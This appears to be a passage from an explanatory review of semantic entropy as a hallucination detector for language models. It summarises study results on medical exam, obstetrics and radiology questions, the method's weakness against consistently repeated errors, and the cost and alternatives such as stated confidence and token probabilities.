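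Semantic entropy was tested on five sets of questions with six models. The measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer.

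### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. They say the method does not help with errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared how well semantic entropy detects errors that vary between answers and errors that stay the same every time, using science and trivia questions. With 15 extra answers sampled per question, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for constant ones. The low figures are expected almost by definition, because an error that never changes has an entropy close to 0.

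Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but they repeated the same wrong answer about as often as the smaller ones, or slightly more often. Semantic entropy can therefore detect a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

Different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) therefore proposes pooling answers from several models. If one model outputs 6 g ten times and another outputs 4 g ten times, the entropy is 0 for each model alone but ln 2, about 0.69, for the pooled answers. Pooling can't detect an error that all the models consistently make.

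### Obstetrics questions

In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o give ten answers to each of 1,670 questions from the British membership exams for obstetricians and gynaecologists. When a language model marked the answers against the exam's, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own wording. When specialists judged the answers to 105 of the questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.97.

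The 0.97 is probably too high. The preprint *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025) breaks down the specialists' verdicts by the number of answer groups. The specialists judged both the largest group and the single answer with the lowest perplexity, which is closer to what a user would see.

| Groups of answers | Largest group correct | Single answer correct |
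|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 57% |
| 2 | 11% | 37% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 13% |
| 5 | 5% | 11% |
| 6 | 0% | 50% |
| 7 | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 33% |

Semantic entropy predicts the verdicts on the largest group very well, but those on the single answer much less clearly. This may be partly because the grouping affects the verdicts on the largest group. The specialists found the grouping fully correct for only 30% of questions, and a group that mixes several meanings is unlikely to match the exam's answer. The gap between the two verdicts in the first row is odd, since all ten answers there supposedly mean the same thing. The specialists recorded separately whether a single answer was correct but different from the exam's, which might explain some of that gap.

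Stable answers were sometimes wrong, even by the more favourable verdicts. Judging by the percentages, 21 questions had a single group of answers, and two of those groups were wrong.

### Radiology images

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) used entropy to decide which questions a model should answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered 706 questions about medical images 15 times each. A trained medical student graded a separate low-temperature answer to each question, and radiologists settled the doubtful cases. The stricter filter rejected questions with an entropy above 0.3 using base-10 logarithms, or about 0.69 nats. It would accept paracetamol answers split nine to one but reject a split of four, three and three.

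| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 706 questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions that passed the filter | 334 | 499 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers that passed | 79 of 341 | 158 of 319 |
| Correct answers rejected | 110 of 365 | 46 of 387 |

(The paper gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1 after filtering, but the gain it reports and its results for the two separate datasets both imply 68.3%. The last two rows follow from the percentages.)

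The filter improved accuracy for both models, but half of GPT-4.1's errors passed it. The worst results were on questions about which abnormality an image showed. GPT-4.1 gave stable answers to 31 of these 125 questions, and 28 of the 31 were wrong.

Much of GPT-4o's improvement came from skipping questions about abnormalities. On the larger dataset of 500 questions, a looser filter kept 392 and raised accuracy from 59.0% to 72.2%. Refusing every question about abnormalities would have kept 375, with an accuracy of 74.1%. The strict filter raised accuracy to 79.0% but kept only 305 questions.

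### Exam questions across specialties

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared several uncertainty measures on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties, using the exams' answer keys instead of clinicians' verdicts. They shuffled the options before each of ten answers and grouped the answers by the option chosen, which avoids most grouping errors. Semantic entropy did best overall across ten open models. *Calibrated?* (2026) also calls it the most consistently calibrated method for clinical questions, meaning its implied confidence comes closest to the actual share of correct answers.

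Results in some fields differ widely from the average, though. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC was 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.71 in clinical laboratory science and 0.50 in speech and language pathology. In speech and language pathology, GPT-4.1 chose the key's answer only 31% of the time, and every other model was also close to the 25% expected from guessing. The models may share errors in this field, or the answer key may be faulty. Entropy can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't use the key.

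Newer reasoning models can also give consistent but wrong answers. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured a model's confidence by how much its sampled answers agreed. By this measure, o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models were overconfident on clinical problems they often got wrong.

### Long answers

Two long replies to a patient may differ without contradicting each other, for example if one discusses diet and the other antibiotics. Comparing the full replies would make the model look uncertain about the facts when only the topics differed.

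For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims. A language model writes questions that each claim could answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. The program computes the entropy of these answers together with the original claim, then averages over the questions. On 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written, this method detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

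In the diverticulitis reply, the claim that the patient needs an operation might become the question "How do doctors usually treat mild, uncomplicated diverticulitis?" If the new answers recommend rest or antibiotics, the entropy is high and the method flags the claim. But if the question leaves out "mild, uncomplicated", some new answers could correctly mention surgery.

The medical evidence comes mostly from short answers. Penny-Dimri and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.88 for answers under 15 characters and 0.73 for those over 60 characters, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sixty characters is about one short sentence, so these results are weak evidence about a full reply to a patient.

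### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model to state its confidence would take less computation than comparing several of its answers. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tried this with nine models on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. The models typically gave confidence scores of 90 to 100 out of 100, whether right or wrong. The AUROC of these scores ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, close to guessing, to 0.70 for GPT-4o.

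The probability that a model assigned to the letter of its chosen option was much more informative, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.87. For GPT-4o, 98% of answers above the best cut-off were correct, but 13% of the model's errors were also above it. This measure needs only one answer, but some companies don't provide the probabilities.

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a written answer also has no single letter whose probability can serve as a confidence score. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, a score based on word probabilities separated diagnoses that physicians judged correct from those they judged incorrect with an AUROC of only 0.67.

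Stated confidence thus adds some information for stronger models, but far too little for a patient to rely on. Bentegeac and colleagues did not test whether combining it with semantic entropy would work better than semantic entropy alone.

### What repeated answers cost

Wienholt and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, compared with less than one cent for each of Zhao and colleagues' LLM grades. The 15 answers account for only $0.11. The rest pays for 210 entailment checks, which compare every pair of answers in both directions. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure compares each new answer with only one member of each group, so 15 answers with the same meaning would need at most 28 checks. Running the calls in parallel keeps the total time to about six seconds.

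Fewer samples may be enough. In SelfCheckGPT's test, reducing the number of samples from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) introduces a statistical estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

Testoni and Calixto also found that a single answer can contain signs of error. For two models that write out their reasoning, they counted the words or word pieces, the self-directed questions and the uses of "Wait". A simple regression on these counts predicted errors almost as well as semantic entropy did. The regression must first be fitted to answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

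For some questions, looking up evidence may be a better use of the money, since FAITH's scores were a better guide than GPT-4o's own uncertainty to which exam questions GPT-4o should skip.
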